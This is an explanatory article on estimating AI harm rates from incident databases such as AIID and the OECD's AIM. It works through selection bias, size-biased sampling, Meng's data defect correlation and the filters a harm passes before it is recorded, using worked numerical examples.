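# Estimating AI harm rates from incident reports: selection bias and its correction

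## What incident databases record and what a harm rate is

An AI incident database collects reports of harms in which an AI system played a part and groups all reports of the same event under one entry. The best known, the AI Incident Database (AIID), held 1,460 incidents in spring 2026. This count alone cannot show how often AI causes harm, because it excludes unreported harms and does not measure how much people used AI over the same years.

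Journalists, volunteers, users and companies decide what to report, and they do not choose at random. A death draws more attention than a wrongly refused loan. This leads to selection bias, the error that arises when an incident's chance of being recorded is related to the quantity someone wants to estimate. Researchers studying drug side effects, complaints to city hotlines and migrant deaths encountered this problem long before AI incident databases existed.

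### The main sources

AIID is a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit. Contributors submit news articles, court filings and social media posts, and human editors decide whether each one describes a new incident, adds to an old one or falls outside the database's scope. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played an important role. In a near harm, something outside the system prevented the harm, such as a worker cutting the power to a dangerous robot. The editors record what sources allege and do not rule on whether it is true.

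According to the AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology*, a research assistant began the collection by taking keywords from two researchers' lists of links and reading the first three pages of Google results. The database still depends on a small number of people. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 5,866 submissions by spring 2026. Of these, 123 named contributors made 4,932, and anonymous contributors made the rest. The database's *About* page credits the lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents. By mid-November 2026, the incident numbers on the database's home page had reached 1828, though these numbers do not give a total count of incidents.

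The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), collects incidents from news coverage without relying on volunteers. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event into clusters. Language models then sort the AI-related clusters, about 1,000 a day, into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The OECD says in one place that about 10 a day are kept, and in another that about 30 are.

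In spring 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. By early December the combined total was about 19,565. This total is not a count of harms, because a hazard is something that could plausibly lead to harm. The models that classify entries also apply this definition broadly. The hazards they recorded on 2 December 2026 include a set of interviews in which Elon Musk warned of human extinction.

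The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) works much like AIID. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, describe both as voluntary, crowdsourced databases that filter what the public submits. Researchers can also combine databases. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) assembled 1,331 incidents involving children from AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD.

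Complaint channels collect reports from users. In the European Union, for example, people can notify online platforms of illegal content under the Digital Services Act. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, combines such notices with disclosures by the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic in an index of incidents. Companies disclose only part of what they know. Developers can gather comprehensive data on failures of their own systems, but outsiders cannot analyse records that stay internal, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out. Laws also require some reports, so far mainly on crashes of automated vehicles and the most serious failures of other systems.

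### Harm events, exposure and the harm rate

A *harm event* is one occurrence of harm in which an AI system played a part, whether or not anyone reports it. N is the number of harm events in a period. *Exposure* (E) is the amount of use in which harm could have occurred, measured, for example, in users, conversations or miles driven. The *harm rate* is N/E, the number of harm events per unit of exposure. The *reporting probability* (π) is the chance that a given harm event ends up in the database. An event has to pass several stages to get there, and many fail at the first. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), Atherton says that all the world's reporting captures "a fraction of the lived realities" of people whom AI has harmed.

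Suppose people hold 1,000,000 conversations with a chatbot in a month, and 200 of them end in harm. The harm rate is 200/1,000,000, or 2 per 10,000 conversations. If each harm event has a reporting probability of 0.05, the database gains πN = 0.05 × 200 = 10 entries on average. An analyst who divides 10 by 1,000,000 gets 1 per 100,000, a twentieth of the true rate. The count will vary by chance, for example from 7 in one month to 13 in another, but averaging over many months does not remove the underestimate, because the average approaches πN/E instead of the true rate, N/E.

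An *unbiased estimator* is a method whose estimates average to the true value over repeated samples. If reviewers read 50,000 randomly chosen conversations from the same month, they would also find 10 harm events on average, and 10/50,000 is the true rate of 2 per 10,000. The estimate from a single sample may still be far off, but the errors average to zero over many samples.

The reviewers and the analyst each have about ten cases, and in both situations a harmful conversation had a 1 in 20 chance of reaching them. The reviewers know that chance because they set it. If the analyst knew that π was 0.05, they could divide 10 by 0.05 and recover the 200 harm events on average. For real incident databases, nobody knows π, and usually nobody outside the companies knows E either.

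Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate N and E for one kind of harm. They looked at conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and counted a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. They estimated that about 12 million of these conversations took place in 2025 and that about 4 million were harmful, a harm rate of one in three. AIID had 12 matching entries for the year. AIM had 77, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories about chatbots.

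The estimates are rough. They apply OpenAI's published figures for ChatGPT to every other company's chatbot, and the researchers allowed for a factor-of-two error in the harm figure. Part of the gap also comes from definitions, since a bad answer in a private conversation seldom becomes news unless someone is hurt or sues. But a factor-of-two error would not explain the difference between 4 million and 12.

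Even the count of 12 AIID entries is hard to interpret, because one entry can describe many harm events. Three of the entries were composite stories, including one about an OpenAI statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. The researchers counted between 10,014 and 110,025 harms described in the 12 entries.

Entries like this are common enough that the editors have needed a policy for them. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against many families. An editor can treat the scandal as one incident or as one for each family. A more recent AIID entry covers more than 8,000 users whom the chat platform Discord reportedly banned by mistake. AIM instead tends to count one event more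 than once, because it is likely to file an article that appears more than four days after an event as a separate event.

### Three quantities that people compute from reports

The simplest statistic to compute from an incident database is the average of some feature among the reported cases. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, for instance, gives severity ratings for a subset of the database's incidents, made by annotators from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. They rated 46 incidents negligible, 19 minor, 12 moderate and 6 severe, and could not settle the severity of another 16. Scoring the four grades from 0 to 3 gives a mean of 61/83, or about 0.73, over the 83 rated incidents. This mean correctly describes those incidents, but it describes AI harm in general only if trivial and severe events are equally likely to enter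 the database. The calculation also leaves out exposure, so the mean would be the same whether the incidents came from a thousand uses of AI or a trillion.

People also compute the share of reports that have some feature. Between May and July 2026 AIID added 148 incidents, and Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, placed 27 of them, or 18%, under scams and impersonation. At least 15 of the 148, or 10%, concerned Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. They were included because Atherton had noticed some reports about manipulated election videos there and worked backwards through the local press. He warns readers not to take such clusters as measures of how often harm occurred. The study of incidents involving children likewise cautions against reading its prevalence figures as global.

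One share deserves separate treatment because it looks so much like a harm rate: the share of reports that involve harm. It is close to 1 whatever the true rate, since hardly anyone reports a conversation in which nothing happened. Let h be the share of conversations that end in harm, π the reporting probability for those, and b the chance that somebody reports an uneventful one. The share of reports involving harm is then

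hπ / (hπ + (1 − h)b).

In the earlier chatbot example, h = 0.0002 and π = 0.05. If b is one in a billion, the share is 99.99%. If the chatbot were ten times safer, with h = 0.00002, the share would fall only to 99.9%.

The editors' rules for AIID reduce b to zero. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to leave out routine errors, false answers that no one relied on, and ordinary outages, even when thousands of users complain, so only harm or near harm remains. AIM's figures for spring 2026 give a lower share because incidents made up 63% of its 14,530 entries and the other 37% were warnings and close calls. The 63% is therefore the share of harms among news reports of actual or possible harm, and it leaves out the uses of AI that went well.

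An incident count has the form of a harm rate only when it is divided by exposure. In air travel, for example, deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the AI Incident Database's page *Defining an “AI Incident”*. Without that division, a count mostly favors little-used products, because a product that almost nobody uses can hardly top a list of incidents, however dangerous it is. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 AI incidents with companies' securities filings, found that OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. But ChatGPT also had about 850 million weekly users by the end of 2025.

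Dividing by exposure corrects for differences in use but not for the reporting probability, so the result estimates πN/E, the number of reports per unit of use. In aviation this matters little for deaths, because fatal airline crashes are almost always recorded and π is close to 1. For AI harms, π may be tiny, and it may differ between products or change over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which relates its incident index to AI usage, gives two reasons for change over time in AIID: growing public attention brings in more reports, while incidents that have become routine get less coverage. Its authors suspect that the second effect is larger, but this is a judgement that can't be tested from the entries alone.

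### What the databases are for

None of this counts against AIID, because its founders did not set out to measure a rate. They modeled it on aviation's accident archives. Paeth and colleagues state its goal as making similar incidents less likely, and Wei and Heim find that learning about safety is the usual stated aim of such databases. One well-documented case can be enough for that purpose. After a Waymo robotaxi reportedly obstructed an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, engineers could work on how the cars yield to emergency vehicles without knowing how often the cars block ambulances.

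The two purposes can conflict. Atherton's search through the Kosovo press improved the archive by preserving cases that foreign media had not covered, but it also made the batch less like a random sample of harm.

The founders of the AI Incident Database told readers to treat it as representative of "public incidents" and not of all known ones, because no law compelled companies to report AI failures the way US airlines must report accidents. The OECD likewise accepts that AIM probably holds only a subset of the world's incidents and hazards, and offers it as a starting point for evidence on policy. Atherton and McGregor advise researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates unless they have a defensible measure of exposure and a clear account of the bias in coverage. Dividing 1,460 by the number of people using AI to get a harm rate meets neither condition.

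## How selective reporting biases an average

### The inspection paradox

Suppose the gaps between buses alternate between 5 and 15 minutes. The average gap is 10 minutes, but a passenger who arrives at a random moment waits 6 minutes 15 seconds on average, which is more than half that gap. The long gaps take up 15 of every 20 minutes, so the passenger has a three in four chance of arriving during one. The average gap that passengers experience is therefore 0.75 × 15 + 0.25 × 5 = 12.5 minutes, and on average they wait for half of it.

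Statisticians call this the inspection paradox or the waiting time paradox. In *Size bias for one and all*, Arratia, Goldstein and Kochman (2013) trace the mistake to treating the gap as random, when only the passenger's moment of arrival is. For a given average gap, the average wait is longer when the gaps are more uneven. If buses arrive independently at a constant average rate, the average wait equals the average gap. *The inspection paradox in stochastic resetting* (2021) gives an example with many very short gaps and a few very long ones, in which the average wait is three times the average gap.

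To get a general formula, let X be the length of a gap, with mean μ and variance σ², and let p(x) be the share of gaps that have length x. A passenger's chance of landing in a gap of length x is proportional to x·p(x). These chances must add up to 1, and the sum of x·p(x) over all lengths is μ, so the chance is x·p(x)/μ. The average length of the gap in which a passenger lands is then

Σ x · x·p(x)/μ = E[X²]/E[X] = μ + σ²/μ,

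because E[X²] = μ² + σ². For the buses, σ² is 25, and 10 + 25/10 = 12.5. The excess σ²/μ is zero only if all gaps have the same length.

In *size-biased sampling*, an item's chance of selection is proportional to its size. Arratia and his co-authors give a textile industry example that the statistician David Cox described in 1969. To estimate the average length of fibres, workers gripped some of them with a pincer, removed the rest and measured what was left. The pincer was more likely to miss short fibres, so the estimate was too high. Similarly, medical screening finds a disproportionate number of slow cases, because a slow disease spends longer in the stage at which a test can find it before symptoms appear. These patients would have survived longer anyway, which makes early treatment look more effective than it is.

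### When the chance of being recorded varies

An incident database would be a size-biased sample of AI harms if each harm event's reporting probability were exactly proportional to its severity. Real reporting is unlikely to be so neat, but a similar formula holds for any reporting probabilities. Let event i have severity xᵢ and reporting probability πᵢ. On average the database gains Σπᵢ entries, and their severities add up to Σπᵢxᵢ. With many events, the average severity of the entries approaches the ratio of the two:

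Σπᵢxᵢ / Σπᵢ = E[πX]/E[π] = μ + Cov(X, π)/E[π].

Here μ is the average severity of all harm events, and the last step uses the definition of covariance, Cov(X, π) = E[πX] − μE[π]. The recorded average is too high if the covariance is positive, meaning that severe events tend to have higher reporting probabilities, and too low if it is negative. Setting π proportional to X gives back the bus formula. For AI harms the covariance is probably positive, and researchers can look for evidence of this in the overlap between databases.

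The recorded average is unbiased when the covariance is zero. Equal reporting probabilities guarantee this but are not necessary. For example, journalists in one country might cover ten times the share of AI harms that journalists in another do. The average severity would still be right if harms were equally severe in the two countries and neither country's journalists favoured severe cases. But the same database would badly misstate where AI harms happen, because a zero covariance for one feature of the events does not imply a zero covariance for another.

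When reporting probability is uncorrelated with severity, selective reporting doesn't bias the average severity, but it can still distort the distribution. For example, if harms of severity 1, 2 and 3 are equally common and have reporting probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, the recorded average is 2, which is correct, but harms of severity 2 make up a fifth of the records instead of a third.

The average severity can be accurate even when the estimated harm rate is far too low. If every harm event has the same reporting probability π, the average is right, but the estimated rate is only π times the true rate, as in the earlier chatbot example. If reporting probabilities vary, the estimated rate is E[π] times the true rate, where E[π] is the average reporting probability over all harm events. For a given E[π], the count doesn't depend on whether severe or mild events are more likely to be reported.

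The covariance formula also applies to shares, since a share is the average of a variable that equals 1 for events with some feature and 0 for the rest. For a share, the formula means that the odds in the database equal the true odds multiplied by the ratio of the reporting probability for events with the feature to that for events without it. According to MIT's overview of AI incidents, 26% of reported incidents would count as high-risk under the European Union's AI Act, which means odds of 26 to 74. If high-risk incidents were ten times as likely as others to enter the database, the true odds would be 2.6 to 74, a share of 3.4%. If they were half as likely, the true share would be 41%.

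### An example with 1,000 harms

Suppose 1,000 harm events occur, most of them mild, and that the reporting probability rises with severity as follows.

| Severity | Harm events | Reporting probability | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 0.01 | 9 |
| 10 | 90 | 0.1 | 9 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 28 |

The severities of all 1,000 events add up to 900 + 900 + 1,000 = 2,800, so the true mean is 2.8. The severities of the 28 expected reports add up to 9 + 90 + 1,000 = 1,099, so their mean is about 39, or 14 times the true mean. Events of severity 100 make up 1% of all events but 36% of the expected reports.

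The covariance formula gives the same result. The average reporting probability is 0.028 and the covariance is about 1.02, so the bias is 1.02/0.028, or about 36.4. Adding the true mean of 2.8 gives 39.2. Each reporting probability in the table is the severity divided by 100, so this is also an exact case of size-biased sampling, and E[X²]/E[X] = 109.9/2.8 gives the same figure.

The count is too low by a factor of 36 and the average is too high by a factor of 14, so the two errors partly cancel when an analyst multiplies the count by the average. The product is 1,099, about 39% of the true total severity. Correcting only the count makes this estimate worse. If the analyst learns from another source that 1,000 harms occurred and multiplies that number by the recorded average, the estimate becomes 39,250, which is fourteen times too high.

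If the database instead recorded every event with probability 0.028, it would still gain 28 reports on average, but the average severity would be unbiased. That average could still be far off in any one batch. About three times in four, the database would miss all ten of the most severe events, and the average would come out near 1.8. This error comes from chance and shrinks as more harms occur and more reports arrive, whereas the bias from selective reporting, which turns 2.8 into 39, does not shrink. An analyst who knew the three reporting probabilities in the table could remove that bias by weighting each report by 1/π.

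### Averaging over reports instead of incidents

The inspection paradox appears again when an incident has several reports, because an average over reports counts the incident once for each report. One page of the AI Incident Database also counts by report, sizing each news source by the number of reports it contributed. If M is the number of reports about an incident, the average over reports equals the average over recorded incidents plus Cov(X, M)/E[M], which is the covariance formula with M in place of π.

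In the example above, suppose that each incident of severity 100 attracts 20 articles, each of severity 10 attracts three, and each of severity 1 attracts one. The 28 incidents then have 236 articles, and the average severity is 86 over articles, compared with 39 over incidents and 2.8 over harm events.

The 28 incidents have 8.4 articles each on average, but an article picked at random concerns an incident with 17 articles on average. A researcher who samples news stories to learn how the press treats AI failures would therefore conclude that the average incident gets about twice as much coverage as it does. *Missing data as data* (Basiri and Brunsdon, 2022) describes a related problem with crowdsourced data, where similar people repeating the same view can make agreement seem widespread.

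Counting each incident once only partly avoids this, because AIM can still split a story that stays in the news for weeks into several incidents. Composite entries cause the opposite error by counting many harm events as one incident. The AIID entry on Discord's mistaken bans counts once in an average over incidents, but it would count more than 8,000 times in an average over harm events and could outweigh every other entry in the database.

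### Why a larger database does not cure the bias

In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, Meng (2018) rewrote the covariance formula so that it separates the quality of a data set from its size. Let R equal 1 for an event that the database records and 0 for an event that it misses, and let f be the fraction of events that it records. The earlier algebra, with R in place of π, gives an error of Cov(R, X)/f. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). The error of the recorded average is therefore

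error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

Meng calls ρ the *data defect correlation*. It is the correlation, over all events, between whether an event is recorded and the quantity the analyst wants to average, and σ is the standard deviation of that quantity. The identity holds however the data were collected, because it only rearranges the definition of the error. In the 1,000-harm example, ρ is 0.61, the middle factor is 5.9 and σ is 10.1, and their product is the error of about 36.

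In a large population, a far smaller correlation causes a serious error. Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election. He guessed that all the polls together might have reached 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. Suppose half of the electorate supported Donald Trump, and that 0.95% of his supporters responded to polls, compared with 1.05% of everyone else. This difference makes ρ about −0.005, close to the value that Meng later calculated from a large election survey. It also puts Trump's share in the polls at 47.5%, an error of 2.5 percentage points. A random sample of 400 people has a standard error of 0.5/√400, which is also 2.5 points, so by this measure the 2.3 million responses are about as accurate as 400 random ones.

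Meng calls this number the effective sample size, which is approximately f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ². A researcher who mistook the 2.3 million responses for a random sample would report a margin of error below 0.1 percentage points, but the estimate would be off by about 75 standard errors.

Random sampling avoids this because it makes ρ shrink as the population grows. Under random sampling, ρ is typically about 1/√N, where N is the population size. For the US electorate, that is less than 0.0001. When people select themselves, nothing makes ρ that small. If ρ stays the same in a larger population, the error grows in proportion to √N relative to that of a random sample of the same size.

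The problem persisted in the 2024 election. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, applied the identity to a survey from that year of 60,000 people whom the pollster had matched to the US adult population. After an adjustment for turnout, ρ for Trump voters was −0.0030, compared with −0.0045 in 2016. The 4,222 responses from Texas were as informative about Trump's share of the state's vote as 19 random responses, and the 88 from Wyoming were as informative as 17. The survey had reached a similar fraction of voters in both states, so the extra responses from Texas added almost no information.

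More reports do not reduce the bias if an AI incident database grows only because more harms occur. With 10,000 harms in the same proportions as before, the database would receive 280 reports instead of 28, and their average would still be about 39. An analyst who treated the reports as a random sample would calculate a 95% confidence interval of about 39 ± 17 from the 28 reports and 39 ± 5 from the 280. Both intervals miss the true value of 2.8, but the second looks more trustworthy because it is narrower. Meng calls this growing confidence in a biased estimate the Big Data Paradox.

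A database can also grow because people record a larger fraction of the harms, but this does not reduce the bias if their preferences about which harms to report stay the same. If every reporting probability doubled, Cov(X, π) and E[π] would both double, leaving the bias unchanged. In Meng's identity, the middle factor would fall, but ρ would rise enough to offset it. The extra records reduce the bias if they concern the kinds of harm that the database used to miss. In the 1,000-harm example, suppose volunteers raised the reporting probability of the mildest harms from 0.01 to 0.1. The database would then receive 109 reports in total, with an average of 10.8 instead of 39.

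Editors of real databases also change where they look. From February to April 2026, the AI Incident Database added 109 incidents while its editor ran concentrated searches of Balkan news sources for cases the database had missed. When searches shift like this, an average over the entries may not converge, even to a wrong value.

Size does help when a data set covers most of the population. Meng compares administrative records that cover 80% of a population with a survey that contacts 1% of it and gets answers from 60% of the people contacted. The records give the more accurate average unless their ρ is more than about 26 times as large as the survey's. AI incident databases cover a far smaller share of cases than those records do, at least for the harmful chatbot conversations that Mengesha and colleagues studied.

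The identity cannot correct the average by itself, because a database contains no direct information about ρ. Every event in it has R = 1, and calculating a correlation with R also requires events that the database missed. Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026) likewise explain in *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*, a review of current methods, that estimating ρ takes outside information or modelling assumptions. Pollsters can get outside information from election results. Chooi used the average ρ from 2016 to correct the 2024 state estimates of Trump's share, which reduced their typical error from 13 percentage points to 5. No one publishes a comparable full count of AI harms.

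Selective reporting also makes it hard to interpret what is absent from a database. If a random sample of n events contains none of some type, a standard rule puts the 95% upper limit on that type's share at 3/n. Basiri and Brunsdon advise accounting for the effective sample size when applying this rule to self-selected data. If none of the 1,460 incidents that AIID held in spring 2026 involved some type of harm, the upper limit on its share of harm events would be about 0.2% if the incidents were a random sample, but 15% if the effective sample size were 20.

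Some harms may have no chance of being recorded. Basiri and Brunsdon give the example of burglary figures from insurance companies, in which uninsured households seem never to be burgled. Many of these households cannot afford an alarm, so homes without alarms would appear to have fewer burglaries than they do, and alarms would look less useful than they are.

### Objections to Meng's framework

Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, object that the framework serves only one goal, estimating an average for a whole population. They helped run a COVID-19 survey that collected about 250,000 responses a week from Facebook users in the United States. Bradley and colleagues had applied Meng's identity to the survey's vaccination estimates and concluded that a week's responses contained no more usable information than a random sample of 20 people. But the survey was designed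 to detect outbreaks and compare places. Reinhart and Tibshirani used simulations to find how large a random sample would have to be to rank the states by vaccination rate as well as the survey did. The sample needed almost 4,000 people for 27 March 2021, when the survey's ranking was near its worst, and 15,000 to 20,000 by summer.

Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, found a similar contrast in the Indian version of the survey. About 25,000 responses a week were as informative as 2 random ones for estimating the share of adults with a first vaccine dose, but as informative as about 1,900 for estimating the change in that share since the previous week. In the US data, the responses were as informative as 7 random ones for the overall rate and about 2,000 for the difference between men and women. Subtracting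 one biased estimate from another removes much of their shared error. This works only if the error is similar in both estimates, and in an incident database it may not be if the editors change where they search.

The objection therefore suggests that some comparisons made with biased data may be sound, but it does not justify using the average severity of recorded AI harms to describe AI harms in general. That use estimates a population average, which is what Meng designed the identity for. He had himself written that a data set can be excellent for one purpose and useless for another.

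Reinhart and Tibshirani also show that ρ is a poor measure of how well someone collects data, because it can change while reporting behaviour stays the same. In their model, half the population is half as likely as the rest to get vaccinated and a quarter as likely to answer the survey. As vaccines become available, ρ rises even though nobody's chance of answering has changed. Similarly, if severe AI harms became more common, the ρ of an incident database could change with no change in how journalists or editors work, so a higher ρ in one year than in another would not show that reporting had become more selective.

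Reinhart and Tibshirani's remaining objection is about measurement error. Meng's identity assumes that the recorded values are correct, as he acknowledged. Reinhart and Tibshirani imagine a random sample from a population that is half vaccinated, with an interviewer so intimidating that everyone claims to be vaccinated. The estimate is 100%, and an analyst who calculated ρ from the error would blame selection, even though the sample was random. In another of their examples, only vaccinated people respond, but half of them misread the question and give the opposite answer. The estimate is 50%, which is correct, and the calculated ρ is about zero, even though selection excluded every unvaccinated person.

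AI incident data contain errors of both scoring and selection. AIID's editors record allegations without ruling on them, and MIT rates severity by running a language-model classifier on AIID's raw reports. The total error of a recorded average is the error in scoring the recorded events plus the error from selecting them, and Meng's identity still describes the second part exactly. His warning about sample size also still applies. Reinhart and Tibshirani accept that their own survey overestimated vaccination and that a large sample does not guarantee accuracy.

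The two parts can also offset each other. Suppose a classifier scored the 28 reports in the 1,000-harm example and rated every event of severity 100 as a 10. The recorded average would fall from 39 to 7.1, which is much closer to the true 2.8, but only because the scoring error cancels some of the selection bias.

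## How an AI harm becomes a database entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm event has to pass before it becomes a database entry. The reporting probability π is the chance that it passes all six. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI played a part, and make a record that survives. The record then has to reach someone who reports it. Finally, the people or software running the database have to pick up the report and decide that it fits their definition of an incident.

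### The six filters

Detection depends mostly on the victims and the people around them. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* describes an AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore that mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, after which armed police handcuffed him. The error was obvious to everyone there. But someone refused credit because a scoring model marked them down for their postcode sees only the refusal, which looks the same as a justified one. To show that the model is unfair, they would need the lender's data on many applicants.

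Victims, police, doctors and journalists decide whether to attribute a harm to AI. AI's role is easy to recognize when a car has no driver, but hard when people can't see the AI. Someone who sends money after a phone call from a cloned voice may never learn that the voice was synthetic, and would then report an ordinary fraud. People also hide their own use of AI. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, suspect that unsanctioned use at work and in universities is common but rarely reported for this reason.

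Recording is most reliable in regulated industries, where investigators document a fatal crash whether or not the company wants them to. Elsewhere, it depends on whether anyone happens to keep evidence. If a user deletes a conversation with a chatbot and the company keeps no copy, relatives who later suspect that the chatbot did harm have no record of what it said.

Whoever holds the record of an AI harm decides whether to disclose it. Companies risk lawsuits and lost customers, victims of sexual deepfakes may not want more attention, and governments may suppress terrorism cases for national security reasons. Court proceedings can still make cases public. For example, a 2026 entry in the AI Incident Database describes a former California police officer who reportedly used a licence-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing, and cites a news story about his guilty plea.

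AIID relies on its contributors to find stories, and AIM relies on software. A story in a small local newspaper enters AIID only if a contributor comes across it. Some contributors set up keyword alerts or use machine translation to search the foreign press, but according to Mengesha and colleagues, most submit articles they happen to read.

The last filter is the database's definition of an incident, which human editors apply at AIID and language models apply at AIM. AIID accepted the case of the police officer, where the harm came from his misuse of the licence-plate reader, but a database limited to malfunctions would have left it out. AIAAIC defines an incident as a "sudden" event, so Li and colleagues point out that harms that build up over months or years, such as the loss of critical thinking skills, are unlikely to appear in it.

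### What happens when the filters multiply

Mengesha and colleagues describe a harm that is likely to be included in a database, in which a US chatbot's shocking answer goes viral and the company then issues a public statement. Their example of a harm that is very unlikely to be included is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having named the problem.

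They give no numbers for these examples, so the probabilities below are invented. Each is the chance that a harm passes a filter, given that it has passed the filters above it, so they can be multiplied even if the filters are related.

| Filter | Viral chatbot failure | Biased credit score |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.95 | 0.1 |
| Attribution to AI | 0.95 | 0.2 |
| Recording | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Disclosure | 0.9 | 0.05 |
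| Capture | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Fit with the definition | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| All six (π) | 0.66 | 0.00008 |

The chatbot failure is about 8,200 times as likely as the credit score to become an entry, although it is at most 18 times as likely to pass any single filter. On these numbers, each recorded chatbot failure represents about 1.5 that occurred, and each recorded credit score represents 12,500.

Fixing one filter would still leave π small. If lenders disclosed every biased score they had on record, π would rise twentyfold, but only to 1 in 625. π is also very sensitive to the guessed probabilities. If the first five probabilities for the credit score were all halved, π would be 1 in 400,000, and if they were all doubled, it would be about 1 in 390. An analyst who estimated π by guessing at each filter could easily be wrong by a factor of 30.

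Because the same model scores every credit applicant, a successful lawsuit over biased scores could reveal thousands of refusals at once, probably as a single database entry. Without such a lawsuit, the database would probably contain none of them.

### How each source selects

The 123 named contributors to AIID made an average of 40 submissions each, but *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that most submitters had sent in a single report and a handful had sent in hundreds. The most active were current or former editors of the database. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) calculated that the top seven submitters accounted for over 70% of the 657 incidents in AIID in May 2024. One of the seven is "Anonymous", which may be many people, but the other six supplied 56%. What these few people read therefore has a large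 effect on what the database contains.

They read mostly English. The Guardian was the most common source in Agarwal and Nene's data, with 143 reports, followed by The Verge and The New York Times, and every other outlet on their list of top sources publishes mainly in English. AIID did not record countries, but AIAAIC did, and 424 of its 905 incidents (47%) were in the United States alone. China had 53 and India 21, together 8% of the incidents, although the two countries have more than a third of the world's population. Heavier use of AI in the United States may explain part of this gap, but we cannot tell how much from the counts.

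AIM searches far more news than volunteers could read, but its four-day limit for grouping articles can give extra entries to harms that stay in the news. If newspapers report a death linked to a chatbot in March, a lawsuit in May and a settlement the following January, AIM may create three incidents where AIID would normally have one. A harm reported in only one article can produce only one entry in either database.

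Lawsuits make public harms that would otherwise stay private, provided that the victim has a lawyer and someone to sue. Courts are especially good at exposing fake citations generated by AI. From February to April 2026, the AI Incident Database added ten incidents in a category that includes fake citations, AI-influenced legal filings and fabricated quotations. Opposing lawyers and judges have reason to check the citations in a court filing, and the court keeps a record of what they find. A fake citation in a consultant's private report may never be read by anyone with a reason to check it.

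Users can file complaints without a journalist or a lawyer, but these complaints tend to miss harm to people who never used the product. In a case from *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, students at a Spanish school used an app to make fake nude images of classmates. The victims were not customers of the app and may not have known which app was used. Li and colleagues found that most of the 499 generative AI incidents they studied harmed people who had not interacted with the system. A database built from user complaints could miss many of these incidents but include frustrating or harmful conversations that no newspaper would cover.

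### What studies of coverage have measured

Researchers often say that incident databases miss slow, private and foreign harms. This is plausible, but few have measured it, because measuring it requires information about harms that are not in the databases.

Li and colleagues expect sensational and familiar harms, such as deepfake impersonation, to be over-reported and problems in the development of AI systems to be under-reported. They note this bias as a limitation of their data but do not estimate its size. They also excluded AIM because software selects its entries and it defines incidents more broadly. Richards and colleagues accept that sampling bias heavily affects AIID's statistics, and use the database to study how companies and the public respond to failures.

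A study of 1,331 incidents involving children found 316 of sexualisation and 79 of addiction or compulsive use. According to the study, this ranking reflects what surfaces in public reporting, since dependency on a chatbot develops in private and seldom produces a single event to report. If an incident of sexualisation were more than four times as likely to enter the data as one of compulsive use, compulsive use would be the more common harm. The study has no data on how these likelihoods compare, so it can't establish which harm is more common.

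Comparing databases gives firmer evidence about capture. *Whose Risks Count?* merged AIID, AIAAIC and AIM and found 9,001 incidents after removing duplicates. AIID and AIAAIC together contributed 2,872, and the other 6,129 came from AIM. If the language models used for the merging sorted the entries correctly, the two human-edited databases lacked about two thirds of the merged incidents. The comparison does not cover harms that all three databases missed.

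The most careful measurements concern whether companies disclose incidents to investors. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, started with 1,389 AIID incidents dated 2019 to 2026 and linked 307 of them to 21 companies listed in the United States. They searched each company's securities filings for the 12 months after the incident. Companies specifically disclosed only four of the 307 incidents (1.3%, 95% confidence interval 0.4% to 3.3%). For three more, the filings mentioned a directly related legal consequence. For most of the rest, the filings contained general warnings about AI, but the warnings matched both the technology and the type of harm for only 84 incidents.

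The seven substantive disclosures mostly involved large losses or formal legal proceedings. Zillow, a property company, reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for its robotaxi business, Cruise. This fits the purpose of securities filings, to tell investors what matters to them. Chincholikar and Chawla stress that a missing disclosure doesn't mean a company broke the law. They found no sign that more severe incidents were more likely to be disclosed, but with so few substantive disclosures they could have detected only a very large difference.

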